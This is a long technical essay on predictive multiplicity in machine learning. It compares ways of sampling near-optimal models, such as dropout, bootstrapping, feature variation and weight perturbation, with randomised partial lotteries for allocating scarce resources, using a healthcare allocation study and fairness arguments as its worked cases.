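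Following one feature at a time can miss much of the range of a feature's importance when features are correlated. In the income example, if the other weight stays at 0.5, the weight on last year's income can only vary between 0.36 and 0.64. Shuffling last year's income among the applicants then raises the mean squared error by 0.36 to 0.65. Across the whole ellipse, where both weights can move together, the rise varies from about 0 to 2.9. This contradicts the argument Li and colleagues make in the 2024 version that a feature's importance reaches its extremes in that feature's own direction.

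### One valley or many

The main objection to all these methods is that they stay near the model they start from. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found in *Deep Ensembles* (2019) that image networks trained from different random weights made clearly different predictions, while networks sampled around one trained solution, including by dropout, made similar ones. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments with copied networks, small changes late in training also left both copies in the same valley of the loss.

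The objection applies to large image networks but not to models whose loss has only one valley. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining found more multiplicity than dropout, the reverse of the result on the tabular data. In the dropout paper's logistic regressions on the census data, the weights from retraining and dropout largely overlapped.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* also compares 100 dropout models made from one trained network with 100 made from five, 20 from each, on CIFAR-10. The share of images with a viable prediction range of about 0.5 rose from roughly 20 percent with one network to 50 percent with five. Both sets had the same number of models, so the increase came from the additional trained networks.

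The same researchers applied dropout to five similar networks trained on the census data and found different amounts of multiplicity around each. They recommend deploying the network with the lowest estimate. But networks with the same design and training data share one Rashomon set if the same cut-off applies to all of them. The differences between the estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much multiplicity the set contains, but they show that sampling around one network can miss conflicts that sampling around another would find.

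Retraining has a different blind spot. A finished training run usually ends near the bottom of a valley, whereas the most extreme predictions in an ellipsoid are on its boundary, where the loss has used up the whole tolerance. Most of an ellipsoid's volume is near the boundary too. The models that use at most half of the tolerance occupy a share of

2^(−d/2)

where d is the number of weights. That is half the volume with two weights, but less than one part in 10¹⁵ with 100. This can explain why perturbing one small network sometimes reveals more conflicts than training hundreds of new ones, and why advice that survived retraining failed under perturbation in the ElliCE tests.

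Training a few networks and perturbing each of them covers both gaps. Dropout adds little time beyond the extra training runs. With adversarial weight perturbation, five starting networks require 5 × n × c runs, so the search is practical only for small data sets or for a few people whose decisions matter most.

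## Randomising decisions near the cut-off

Unlike the other four methods, a lottery near the cut-off keeps a single model and varies only who gets a place. Its allocations therefore do not come from a Rashomon set, as Jain and colleagues note in their healthcare comparison. The lottery can also affect different people from those whose outcomes depend on the choice of model. Suppose there are 250 places, and one near-optimal model ranks an applicant 600th while another ranks her 200th. A sample that contains both models shows that her outcome depends on the model, but a lottery near the first model's cut-off never selects her. Two people just either side of the cut-off may also swap outcomes in a lottery even if every near-optimal model ranks them in the same order.

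### The partial lottery

The lottery in the healthcare comparison comes from Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. The designer chooses how many places to draw, r, and how many people to draw them from, m. The procedure is then:

1. Rank everyone by score and give k − r places to the top scorers.
2. Enter the next m people in the lottery.
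3. Draw one of them, giving each person a probability equal to her score divided by the total score of everyone still in the lottery.
4. Remove the winner and repeat step 3 until all r places are full.

Suppose three people with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 compete for two places. Their chances in the first draw are 40, 33 and 27 percent. Over both draws, their chances of getting a place are about 75, 68 and 58 percent. Higher scores still help, but the final chances are closer together than the scores, because a winner leaves the lottery and the others get another try.

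In their main setting, Jain and colleagues allocate a quarter of the k places by lottery among a group of k/2 people. With 1,000 people and 250 places, the top 188 people (after rounding) are certain of a place, the next 125 enter a lottery for the remaining 62 places, and the other 687 have no chance.

### How much the outcomes vary

There are C(125, 62), or about 3 × 10³⁶, ways to fill the 62 places. A thousand draws contain 499,500 pairs, so if all ways are equally likely, the probability that at least two draws match is about 10⁻³¹. As expected, Jain and colleagues report 1,000 unique allocations from 1,000 draws.

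One can also calculate the lottery's pairwise consistency in advance. It is 1 for people outside the lottery. If everyone in the lottery has the same chance p = r/m, theirs is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all n people gives

expected consistency = 1 − 2p(1 − p) · m/n

With m = 125 and p close to 0.5, consistency is 1 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.94. Doubling both r and m leaves p unchanged but puts 250 people in the lottery, so consistency falls to 0.88. The table compares the formula with the values Jain and colleagues report for three selection rates. The ranges cover different shares of qualified people.

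| Share of people selected | Formula, main setting | Reported | Formula, both doubled | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.975 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88–0.90 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81–0.84 |

The formula is too low in the last row because the real lottery weights people by score. If their chances differ, with an average of p and a variance of V, the formula becomes

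expected consistency = 1 − 2(p(1 − p) − V) · m/n

so unequal chances can only raise consistency. When 125 people have scores between 0.5 and 0.3, their chances range from about 58 to 41 percent, and the effect on consistency is less than 0.001. When the lottery covers the middle 500 of 1,000 people, scores can differ much more. A consistency of 0.84 is what one would get if half of those 500 people had an 80 percent chance and the other half had 20 percent.

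The diversity of the partial lottery therefore comes mostly from the designer's choice of r and m. A designer who wants a consistency of 0.90 can choose to draw 100 places among 200 people before knowing anything about the data. By contrast, the consistency of bootstrapped models partly reflects how much the training data determine each person's outcome.

### A lottery over everyone

Jain and colleagues also test a lottery with no certain places and no excluded group. Each person's weight in the draw is a sigmoid-logit transformation of her score x:

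weight = 1 / (1 + [x(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − x))]^(−v))

μ is set to 1 − k/n, which is 0.75 when a quarter of people get places, and the values tried for v are 2 and 5. A score equal to μ gets a weight of 0.5. The transformation multiplies the log-odds distance between x and μ by v, so a larger v separates high scores from low ones more sharply.

| Score | Weight, v = 2 | Weight, v = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
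| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

Anyone with a score above zero can win, and even the top scorer can lose. How much the outcomes vary depends on the scores as well as the settings. With a quarter of people selected and v = 5, consistency was 0.97 when 19 percent of patients qualified, 0.93 when 32 percent did, and 0.73 when 55 percent did. The partial lottery stayed at 0.94 in all three cases. A likely reason for the drop is that weights level off near 1, so a large group of high scorers have almost equal chances. An equal-chance lottery for 250 places among 550 people would also have a consistency of 0.73.

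### Claims and repeated exclusion

Jain, Creel and Wilson base their moral case on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, for example because she needs or deserves it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a lottery ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", because she had a chance of receiving the kidney. Broome adds that if equal claims require equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should not reduce a person's chance to zero. He therefore proposes a lottery that weights each person's chance by the strength of her claim.

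The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In the example that Jain, Creel and Wilson discuss, a patient with a 1 percent chance of surviving after treatment could win against one with a 99 percent chance. They answer with a partial lottery, which settles the clearest cases by score and draws lots only among people with similar claims.

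Their other argument concerns people whom every decision-maker rejects. They cite a report that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies buy hiring tools from the same vendor. Suppose three employers use the same model to choose 250 people each from the same 1,000 applicants. With top-k selection, all three reject the same 750 people. If each employer instead holds its own partial lottery in the main setting, about 16 of the 125 people in the lottery lose all three draws, and the number rejected by all three employers falls to about 703. Doubling r and m lowers it to about 656. Most of the people still rejected by all three rank too low to enter either lottery.

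Jain, Creel and Wilson found in simulations with at least three decision-makers that lotteries lowering expected utility by 2 percent could reduce the share of people whom everyone rejects by over 20 percent. They assumed that most claims are close to average, which puts many people near the cut-off.

### The cost in expected utility

A lottery sometimes selects a lower-scoring person over a higher-scoring one. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities of being qualified and fall evenly from 0.5 to 0.3 across the 125 people in the lottery. Top-k selection takes the upper half, whose scores average 0.45, while the winners of an equal-chance draw average 0.40. Over 62 places, the lottery selects about three fewer qualified people, which lowers utility by just over one percentage point.

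Jain, Creel and Wilson found a similar loss in Swiss data on unemployed people. They simulated giving job-search support and training to the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed for at least a year. Averaged over three types of model, 63.3 percent of those selected stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44 percent of everyone in the data. Drawing half of the places among the k people closest to the cut-off lowered the 63.3 percent by only 0.8 percentage points. Larger lotteries lowered the share more. For decision trees, it fell from 62.9 to 58.9 percent when 74 percent of the places were drawn among 39 percent of the people.

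They reply that even this loss may not be real, because the scores are too uncertain to show who would benefit most. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a decision-maker trusts a complete probability model, some non-random choice always maximises expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is an average over the allocations it might draw, so the best of those allocations has an expected utility at least as high.

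Their own case for lotteries applies when the decision-maker has no probabilities she trusts, only a range of plausible quality for each candidate. If candidates A and B compete for one place and their ranges overlap, a policy of always choosing A selects the worse candidate whenever B is better. A coin toss has an even chance of selecting the better candidate, whichever one that is, so its worst case is better. The ranges can come from the predictions of several plausible models, so a sample from a Rashomon set could help decide who enters a lottery.

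Another method that Jain, Creel and Wilson propose is similar. They train 11 models on random halves of the training data and give a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top k. They fill the remaining places by a lottery among those whom only some models put there, weighted by the share of models that did. With random forests on the Swiss data and a quarter of people selected, this lowered utility from 64.3 to 64.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for an equally large lottery near the cut-off. But with decision trees and a tenth of people selected, it lowered utility from 69.5 to 64.6 percent, while the lottery near the cut-off lowered it only to 68.3 percent.

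### Two new cut-offs

A partial lottery replaces one sharp cut-off with two smaller ones. In the example with 250 places, the person ranked 188th is certain of a place, while the person ranked 189th has perhaps a 58 percent chance. The person ranked 313th has about a 41 percent chance. The person ranked 314th has none, although Broome's argument about slightly weaker claims applies to her too.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, measured this problem using review scores from two machine learning conferences. Under two existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose the Clipped Linear Lottery instead, in which a person with score u has a chance of

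w·u + b, or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1

The designer chooses the slope w, and b is whatever number makes the chances add up to k. With two places, w = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, b is −0.6 and the chances are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If one person's score changes by 0.01, the changes in everyone's chances add up to at most 2w × 0.01, which is 0.04 in this example. A flatter slope makes the chances more stable but moves the lottery further from top-k selection, so it loses more utility.

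### Biased scores

If a model scores a group of people too low, a lottery based on those scores will give them too small a chance. In the healthcare data, all the near-optimal models that Jain and colleagues sampled gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick White patients. A partial lottery does not help people whom this bias pushes below the lottery group.

Greater scarcity can make this worse. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse a rule that serves groups in order of priority and draws lots only within the group where resources run out. They show that the ratio between two populations' chances of receiving help can grow without limit as resources shrink. Reserving some resources for every priority group ensures that none is shut out completely.

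Jain, Creel and Wilson respond that top-k selection has the same biases and repeats the same mistakes every time. They also propose a separate lottery for people who differ greatly from those in the training data, since a model has little basis for scoring them. On US census data, this second lottery lowered the utility of a logistic regression by 3.8 points, from 86.1 to 82.3 percent, while a lottery of the same size near the cut-off lowered it by 0.4 points. When the bias is known, correcting the scores is better, because a lottery only spreads the errors over more people.

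### Accountability for chance decisions

Someone who loses a lottery may feel that nobody has given her a reason. The organisation can tell her the rule, her score and her chance of winning, which is more than many applicants learn from top-k selection. It can also let others check the draw by committing to a procedure in advance and taking the random numbers from a public source that nobody controls. Without such safeguards, an official could repeat the draw until a favoured applicant wins.

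Jain, Creel and Wilson don't think inconsistent human judgement can replace a deliberate lottery, because social biases can concentrate human errors on marginalised groups. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant's case separately, not against other people's claims.

Public acceptance may be harder to win. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 people in the US what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Participants chose a random outcome in 27.9 percent of the comparisons that offered it, and a human expert in 79.5 percent. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may expect machine learning to find the best allocation, and so find chance too crude. But the survey offered a plain random choice, not a lottery that guarantees places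 to the strongest candidates, and many of its scenarios had no fixed number of places. When participants could suggest their own solutions, they often proposed chance for flight upgrades, where seats are limited.

Research funders have had more success with lotteries based on reviewers' scores. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which most scientists with doctorates supported some randomness in awarding grants.

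## The five methods compared on one healthcare task

Jain and colleagues ran all five methods on the same kind of patient data, so we can compare how much each changes who gets a place. The methods rank differently depending on the measure. Training on bootstrap samples gave almost twice as many unique allocations as varying the features, but the feature-based models disagreed more about individual patients and reached more of those who qualified.

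### The patients and the simulations

The data come from a programme at a large academic hospital, which used a proprietary risk score to choose patients for extra, coordinated care. The hospital automatically identified anyone whose score was in the top 3 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. The score predicted healthcare costs, and Black patients in the United States generally incur lower costs than equally sick White patients.

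The hospital's records were too sensitive to publish, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a semi-synthetic version that closely resembles them. According to *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023), each record lists a patient's age, sex and race, as well as illnesses, costs, test results and medications from the previous year. It also gives several outcomes for the current year, including total costs and the number of active chronic illnesses.

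Jain and colleagues simulated a choice among 1,000 patients and repeated it 250 times in each setting. Across the settings, 10, 25 or 50 percent of patients get a place, and 19, 32 or 55 percent qualify for one. Each of the four samplers keeps the models whose validation loss is within 0.01 of the best model that sampler found. Top-k selection then turns each model's scores into an allocation.

The setting with 25 percent selected and 32 percent qualified is good for comparing the methods because 320 qualified patients compete for 250 places. Even someone who knew exactly who qualified would have to turn away 70 of them, or 22 percent, and could choose those 70 in many ways. With 19 percent qualified, there would be more places than qualified patients, and the ideal allocation would include all 190.

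### Unique allocations

In this setting, the methods produced very different numbers of unique allocations.

| What the method varies | Near-optimal models | Unique allocations | Unique per 100 models or draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,674 | 502 | 30 |
| Training data (bootstrap) | 997 | 997 | 100 |
| Data order (successive epochs) | 959 | 75 | 8 |
| Weights (adversarial perturbation) | 999 | 54 | 5 |
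| Decision rule (partial lottery) | 1, with 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 100 |

The difference in sample size doesn't explain why the bootstrap gives more unique allocations than the feature method. A random draw of 997 of the 1,674 feature-based models would give at most 502 unique allocations. It would give at least 299 on average, because the expected number of unique allocations rises more slowly with each added model, so 60 percent of the models yield at least 60 percent of the allocations. The bootstrap gives almost twice as many as even the maximum of 502.

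Ties are also unlikely to explain much of the feature method's count. Whole-number risk scores often give many patients the same total. If the researchers had broken large ties at the cut-off randomly, almost every model would have produced a new allocation. The 1,674 models produced only 502 different allocations, which suggests that the researchers used a fixed rule or that few patients tied at the cut-off.

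The low count for weight perturbation is more surprising, since the method is designed to find extreme predictions. But a large change in a patient's score alters an allocation only if it moves someone across the cut-off. Hsu and Calmon list eight people from the COMPAS data whose scores the method could change a great deal. One is a 45-year-old with 20 prior offences, whose score ranged from 0.03 to 0.35. For four of the eight, even the highest score was below 0.5, so a rule with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat them the same under every model found. In top-k selection, the cut-off is the score of the last patient selected, and a patient far below it will also stay out unless her score rises enough to overtake others. Each perturbation also targets only one person, so if the other patients keep roughly the same order, most of the resulting allocations will be identical.

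The bootstrap and the lottery both reached the maximum count of distinct allocations, so the table cannot show which of them varies more. It gives only a weak lower limit on how many different allocations the bootstrap could produce. If the bootstrap drew from N equally likely allocations, 997 draws without a repeat would be surprising unless N were above about 166,000, which is a tiny fraction of the number of ways to choose 250 patients from 1,000.

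### A different order by other measures

Jain and colleagues also report how many qualified patients every model in a sample rejects. None of the models found would have given these patients a place. With 320 qualified patients, the percentages convert to the following counts.

| What the method varies | Qualified patients rejected by every model | Number of patients | Selected by at least one model |
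|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10% | 32 | 288 |
| Training data | 16% | 51 | 269 |
| Weights | 27% | 86 | 234 |
| Data order | 29% | 93 | 227 |

Two pairs of methods have changed places. Varying the features is now ahead of the bootstrap, despite producing half as many unique allocations. Weight perturbation is now slightly ahead of shuffling, despite producing 54 unique allocations to shuffling's 75.

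The feature method also does better on pairwise consistency, where lower is better, with 0.95 against 0.97 for the bootstrap. Two randomly chosen feature-based allocations therefore give different outcomes to about 50 of the 1,000 patients, with 25 losing a place and 25 gaining one. Two bootstrap allocations differ for about 30 patients, 15 in each direction.

The bootstrap can produce more allocations but less variation, perhaps because the two kinds of model change in different ways. Resampling the training cases slightly shifts a neural network's scores for almost everyone, so some patients close to the cut-off will nearly always trade places, which is enough for a new allocation. In a risk score with only a few features, replacing one condition with another changes the total of everyone who has just one of the two conditions and leaves other patients' totals unchanged. The allocation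 stays the same if none of the affected patients is near the cut-off, but changes a lot at once if many are.

A common way of judging samplers gives conflicting results here. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* treats one empirical Rashomon set as a better approximation of the full set than another if it gives higher estimates of multiplicity. By that criterion, the bootstrap is the better sampler if we count allocations, but the feature method is better if we count qualified patients selected by at least one model.

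The share of patients whom every model rejects also measures something different from consistency. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) distinguishes whether models agree about a person from whether they all get her wrong. Models that differ overall can still make the same mistake about a particular patient, while models that rarely disagree may do so about exactly the people whom one of them misjudges. Overall agreement therefore doesn't show whether any model would select a particular qualified patient, which is what matters to her.

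### How far the samplers are comparable

The comparison varies the kind of model as well as the sampling method. The feature method uses FasterRisk's linear scores with whole-number points, while the other three samplers use neural networks. So the larger shifts between feature-based allocations could come from the features, the coarse scores or both. To separate these effects, one could train neural networks on different feature subsets and fit FasterRisk to bootstrap samples with the features held fixed.

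Another analysis of the same hospital data shows how much results can depend on the model class and other settings. Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied ordinary linear models. For each patient the baseline model selected, they used an optimisation program to look for a near-optimal linear model that would drop that patient from the top k. At the widest tolerances they tried, such a model existed for just over 2 percent of the selected patients when the target was total cost, and just over 1 percent when it was the number of chronic illnesses.

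These are worst-case figures, yet they are far below the average difference between two of Jain and colleagues' feature-based allocations, which is 25 of 250 selected patients, or 10 percent. Allocations could not differ that much if only 2 percent of the selected patients could ever lose their place, so the two studies must have examined very different sets of models. Model class is only one of several possible reasons, because Watson-Daniels and colleagues also used squared error as the loss, only some of the features and patients, and their own range of tolerances.

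The samplers also had different cut-offs, because each sampler's tolerance starts from its own best model. The methods' average losses differ by up to about 0.01, which is as large as the tolerance. Suppose the best feature-based model has a loss of 0.408 and the best bootstrapped network has a loss of 0.400. The feature method then accepts losses up to 0.418, while the bootstrap accepts them only up to 0.410. With a single cut-off of 0.410, some of the feature-based models would drop out, and those might be the ones that disagree most. Reporting the results again with one reference model for all four samplers would show whether the different cut-offs affect the comparison, without any new training.

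Adversarial weight perturbation produces models near the edge of the Rashomon set, where predictions can differ most from those of the original network, whereas bootstrapped networks may have any loss below the cut-off. Being near the edge should help weight perturbation find varied allocations, which makes its low count more surprising.

The models from successive epochs all come from one training run, so we can't infer from the 75 unique allocations how many 959 separate runs would produce. Shuffling also had the largest number of qualified patients rejected by every model, so a comparison that included separate runs would be especially useful.

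All of the results come from one data set and one tolerance, and earlier experiments give good reason to expect the methods to rank differently elsewhere. On other tabular data, *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* found the most multiplicity with adversarial weight perturbation, although it measured scores and yes-or-no predictions, with no limit on the number of places. The tolerance can matter too. When Apicella and colleagues widened it for the CIFAR-10 images, ambiguity rose at first and then levelled off. Without a similar check on the healthcare data, we cannot tell whether the gaps between the samplers would grow or shrink at a tolerance of 0.005 or 0.02.

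The difference between 54 and 997 unique allocations would probably remain after most of these corrections. The smaller difference between consistencies of 0.95 and 0.97 might disappear, because the model class and the reference model both differ between those two results.

### Whether the lottery is fairest

Jain and colleagues ran the comparison to test three benefits that other researchers hope to get from the Rashomon set. First, a developer could search the set for a less discriminatory model. Second, if organisations used different near-optimal models, the same people would not be rejected everywhere. Third, combining the models into an ensemble, or reconciling them by using their disagreements to correct at least one of them, would make decisions fairer.

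All three hopes depend on the models selecting different people. A developer who searches 54 allocations for one that treats Black patients better has few options, even if she trained 999 models. If every model rejects a patient, organisations that use different models will all reject that patient, and a majority vote won't change that.

Averaging the models' scores can occasionally do so. Suppose there is one place, and two models score three patients as follows.

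| Model | Ana | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The average of the two models selects Ben even though neither model does so alone. This requires models that differ greatly on the patients ahead of him. If both models put the same patient first, so does the average.

In Jain and colleagues' results, the lottery mostly does better than the samplers on the fairness metrics, but the feature-based models beat it in some settings. The paper nevertheless concludes that the lottery does better than every sampler on every fairness metric.

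In its main setting, the lottery can give places only to the 313 highest-scoring patients, so everyone else has no chance. With feature-based models, only 32 qualified patients got no place under any model. For the lottery to exclude as few, at least 288 of those 313 patients would have to be qualified.

That is close to impossible if the lottery's model is about as good as the shuffled networks. Together, those 959 networks selected about 227 qualified patients, so on average a single network can have put at most 227 in its top 250. To reach 288, at least 61 of the 63 patients ranked 251st to 313th would have to qualify. A useful model would not rank patients so that nearly everyone just below the cut-off qualified while about one in eleven above it did not.

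A larger lottery could leave out as few qualified patients as the feature-based models. If the designer doubles both the number of places and the number of people in the draw, 375 patients have a chance of a place. The lottery would then match the feature-based models if 218 of the top 250 patients and 70 of the next 125 qualify. But it would guarantee places to only the top 125 and would lose more utility.

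The lottery's advantage in consistency is also smaller than it may look. Its value is 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the feature-based models, and a slightly smaller draw of 52 places among 104 patients would have raised it to about 0.95.

### All allocations with the same utility

Jain and colleagues compare the methods with a much larger collection, the equal-utility allocations, which select as many truly qualified people as a reference allocation does. Here n′ = 320 of the n = 1,000 patients qualify. Suppose the reference allocation gives k′ = 218 of the k = 250 places to qualified patients, a utility of about 87 percent. One can choose 218 qualified patients in C(320, 218) ways and 32 unqualified ones in C(680, 32) ways, so the number of allocations with the same utility is

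C(320, 218) · C(680, 32) ≈ 4 × 10^140

Compared with this, 54 and 997 are equally negligible. The expected consistency of the equal-utility allocations is more informative. If one draws them at random, each with the same probability, every qualified patient has the same chance p of a place, and every unqualified patient has the same chance q:

p = k′ / n′ = 218 / 320 ≈ 0.681

q = (k − k′) / (n − n′) = 32 / 680 ≈ 0.047

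A patient with chance p has the same outcome in two draws with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). Averaging over both groups gives

expected consistency = (n′/n) · [1 − 2p(1 − p)] + (1 − n′/n) · [1 − 2q(1 − q)]

≈ 0.32 × 0.566 + 0.68 × 0.910 ≈ 0.80

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed utility. It would be about 0.76 if the reference allocation gave 200 places to qualified patients, and about 0.82 if it gave them 227, the highest number consistent with the shuffling results.

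The next table converts consistency into people.

| Source of the allocations | Consistency | Outcomes that differ between two allocations | Selected patients replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (bootstrap) | 0.97 | 30 | 15 |
| Features | 0.95 | 50 | 25 |
| Partial lottery | 0.94 | 60 | 30 |
| All equal-utility allocations | 0.80 | 200 | 100 |
| Equal-chance lottery for everyone | 0.625 | 375 | about 188 |

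Two random equal-utility allocations differ in four times as many outcomes as two feature-based allocations, and in more than three times as many as two draws of the partial lottery. The contrast is even sharper in the share of qualified patients who are never selected. Each qualified patient gets a place in about 68 percent of equal-utility allocations, so 1,000 random ones would practically certainly select every qualified patient at least once. The four samplers left out between 10 and 29 percent of qualified patients.

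In this sense, the near-optimal models represent the acceptable allocations poorly. A hospital might tell a rejected patient that it considered a thousand good models and none selected her. But if she is qualified, replacing any selected qualified patient with her would produce an allocation that is just as good by the hospital's own measure.

### The benchmark requires hindsight

However, nobody could draw from the equal-utility allocations when the places have to be filled, because choosing 218 qualified and 32 unqualified patients requires already knowing who is qualified. A hospital that knew this would fill all 250 places from the qualified group, and random allocations of that kind have an expected consistency of 0.89. The benchmark varies more because it reproduces the model's error rate but distributes the errors at random.

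A small example shows what a model lacks. Suppose ten patients have identical records, six of them will turn out to qualify, and five places remain. Every model gives all ten the same score, whatever its weights and however one trained it. Suppose the hospital breaks the tie by some fixed rule and happens to select four qualified patients. The number of allocations with the same utility is

C(6, 4) · C(4, 1) = 15 × 4 = 60

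There are 252 ways to fill the five places. A lottery among the ten patients would draw one of those 60 allocations only 24 percent of the time, and would select three qualified patients on average. Nothing in the records distinguishes the 60 allocations from the other 192, so a sampler that fails to produce exactly these allocations has not missed any models.

At decision time, the hospital can only estimate utility. Jain, Creel and Wilson, in their earlier case for randomising, define expected utility as the average probability of being qualified among the people selected:

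expected utility = (1/k) Σ pᵢ, summed over everyone who gets a place

If all the probabilities differ, exactly one allocation has the highest expected utility, and top-k selection finds it. Every other allocation looks worse in advance, even though a vast number will turn out to be equally good. A benchmark for what a decision-maker could have done would therefore need a tolerance, for example by including all allocations whose expected utility is within one percentage point of the best. This set would be smaller than the set of equal-utility allocations in that it would rarely give places to patients with very low scores. But it would also include allocations that later turn out to have selected fewer qualified patients than the reference did.

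The gap between 0.95 and 0.80 therefore does not only measure how badly the samplers explore the Rashomon set. Even a complete list of near-optimal models could leave a large gap, because all these models rely on the same incomplete records. How much of the gap a better sampler could close is unknown.

After the fact, the benchmark can still show that achieving a given utility did not require rejecting any particular qualified patient, which matters to a patient who wants to know whether her rejection was unavoidable. But a plaintiff who proposes a less discriminatory alternative would need a rule that the hospital could have used at the time, and this allocation depends on outcomes nobody had yet seen.

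### Three causes

Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to three causes: the limits of the sampling methods, always selecting the people with the best scores, and structural biases that all the near-optimal models share. The comparison supports each cause to a different degree.

The evidence that samplers miss relevant models is strong. Every model found by adversarial weight perturbation rejected the same 86 of the 320 qualified patients. Only 32 patients were rejected by every model from the feature method, so at least 54 of the 86 are selected by some feature-based model. A researcher with only the perturbed networks would have wrongly concluded that these patients' outcomes did not depend on the choice between models that predict about equally well. Some of the 54 may have been selected because of the different model class or cut-off, but a large neural network can usually approximate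 a simple linear score closely, so its Rashomon set probably contains similar models if their losses are low enough.

Top-k selection discards much of the variation that a sampler finds. The 999 perturbed networks, for example, produced only 54 allocations. The lottery changed only the decision rule, yet it replaced more patients between two draws than the bootstrap did with 997 separately trained networks. A hospital could combine the two sources of variation by choosing a near-optimal model at random and then holding a partial lottery based on its scores. This would give a chance to patients whom either method alone would always reject. Jain and colleagues compare the methods only separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

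The third cause concerns patients whom all the models score too low. The models in the comparison gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick White patients, and neither sampling more similar models nor holding a lottery near the cut-off would correct that. *Monoculture Robust Learning* points out that a large Rashomon set offers potential diversity, but many models with different structures can still misclassify the same person.

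Changing what the model predicts may help such patients more than changing the model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained linear models on the hospital data to predict total costs, avoidable costs or the number of chronic illnesses, then used each model to select the top 3 percent of patients. The share of Black patients among those selected differed by more than ten percentage points depending on the target. The models were otherwise similarly useful for finding patients with high needs. For example, the selected patients' share of all patients' total costs differed by less than five percentage points.

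They then combined the three predictions into a weighted average and searched for the weights that selected the most Black patients. Those weights were 95 percent on chronic illnesses and 5 percent on total costs. Across all possible weights, nearly 5 percent of the selected patients could lose their place, compared with 1 to 2 percent across near-optimal models of a single target. These combinations do not belong to one Rashomon set in the usual sense, because they predict different outcomes. A hospital would have to defend each of them as a reasonable definition of need.

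Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10 percent of patients under every combination of the three targets, and more than half of those selected were the same each time.

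## What a sample can and cannot show about the full set

If two near-optimal models in a sample give the same person different decisions, the full set contains a conflict, but agreement within the sample doesn't rule one out. In the healthcare comparison, all 999 perturbed networks rejected at least 54 qualified patients whom some feature-based model selected.

### Measures that can only rise

If every sampled model belongs to the full Rashomon set, a sample can understate ambiguity, discrepancy, the width of the viable prediction range and Rashomon Capacity, but not overstate them. Each is a worst-case measure over the set, so leaving models out cannot increase it.

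A cut-off based on a pool's own best model can be too loose. Some models in the pool then lie outside the full set, and the measured ambiguity can be too high. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* reduces this risk when comparing samplers by taking the best model across all of them as a common reference.

The paper proposes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU give their customers a tool that shows how much near-optimal models disagree about each person. People would then review the cases where the models disagree a lot. If the sample behind the tool is incomplete, the models will seem to agree on some of those cases, and nobody will review them.

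### Noise in the held-out loss

A finite test set can let in models that are not good enough and shut out models that are. Suppose two networks have the same true error rate and disagree on 10 percent of cases. On 1,000 test cases, the gap between their measured error rates has a standard deviation of

√(0.10 / 1,000) = 0.01

or one percentage point. If one of them is the reference and the tolerance is 0.01, the other has about a 16 percent chance of missing the cut-off. A network that is truly two points worse has about the same chance of getting in. With 100,000 test cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.001 and both mistakes become very unlikely.

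Using the best model in the pool as the reference makes the problem worse, because its measured result is partly luck. If 100 equally good networks differ in this way, the luckiest will appear about 1.8 points better than average on 1,000 cases. A tolerance of 0.01 would then keep only about 15 of the 100.

In the AI Act study's artificial data, half of the cases have random labels, so no classifier can be right more than about 75 percent of the time in the long run. Yet the best of some 30,000 decision trees scored 78.2 percent on the 2,000 test cases. This hardly matters with the study's wide tolerance of 0.1, but a tolerance of 0.01 would have put the cut-off at 77.2 percent, which trees could reach only by luck.

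*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) avoids luck in the outcomes by computing how often a model would be right on average, given each person's probability of the outcome. If an applicant with a 30 percent chance of repaying happens to repay, counting actual outcomes would score a model that approved her as correct, although refusing her was the better bet. The probabilities are themselves estimates, so the method removes this luck but introduces possible errors from the model that supplies them.

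### Averages can err in either direction

A larger sample can lower an average measure as well as raise it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 models in a full Rashomon set refuse an applicant. A sample of ten models from the set might include five that refuse her, or none. The AI Act study uses the conflict ratio, which is the share of models that give the less common decision. In this example, the ratio is 0.05 for the full set but 0.5 or 0 for the sample.

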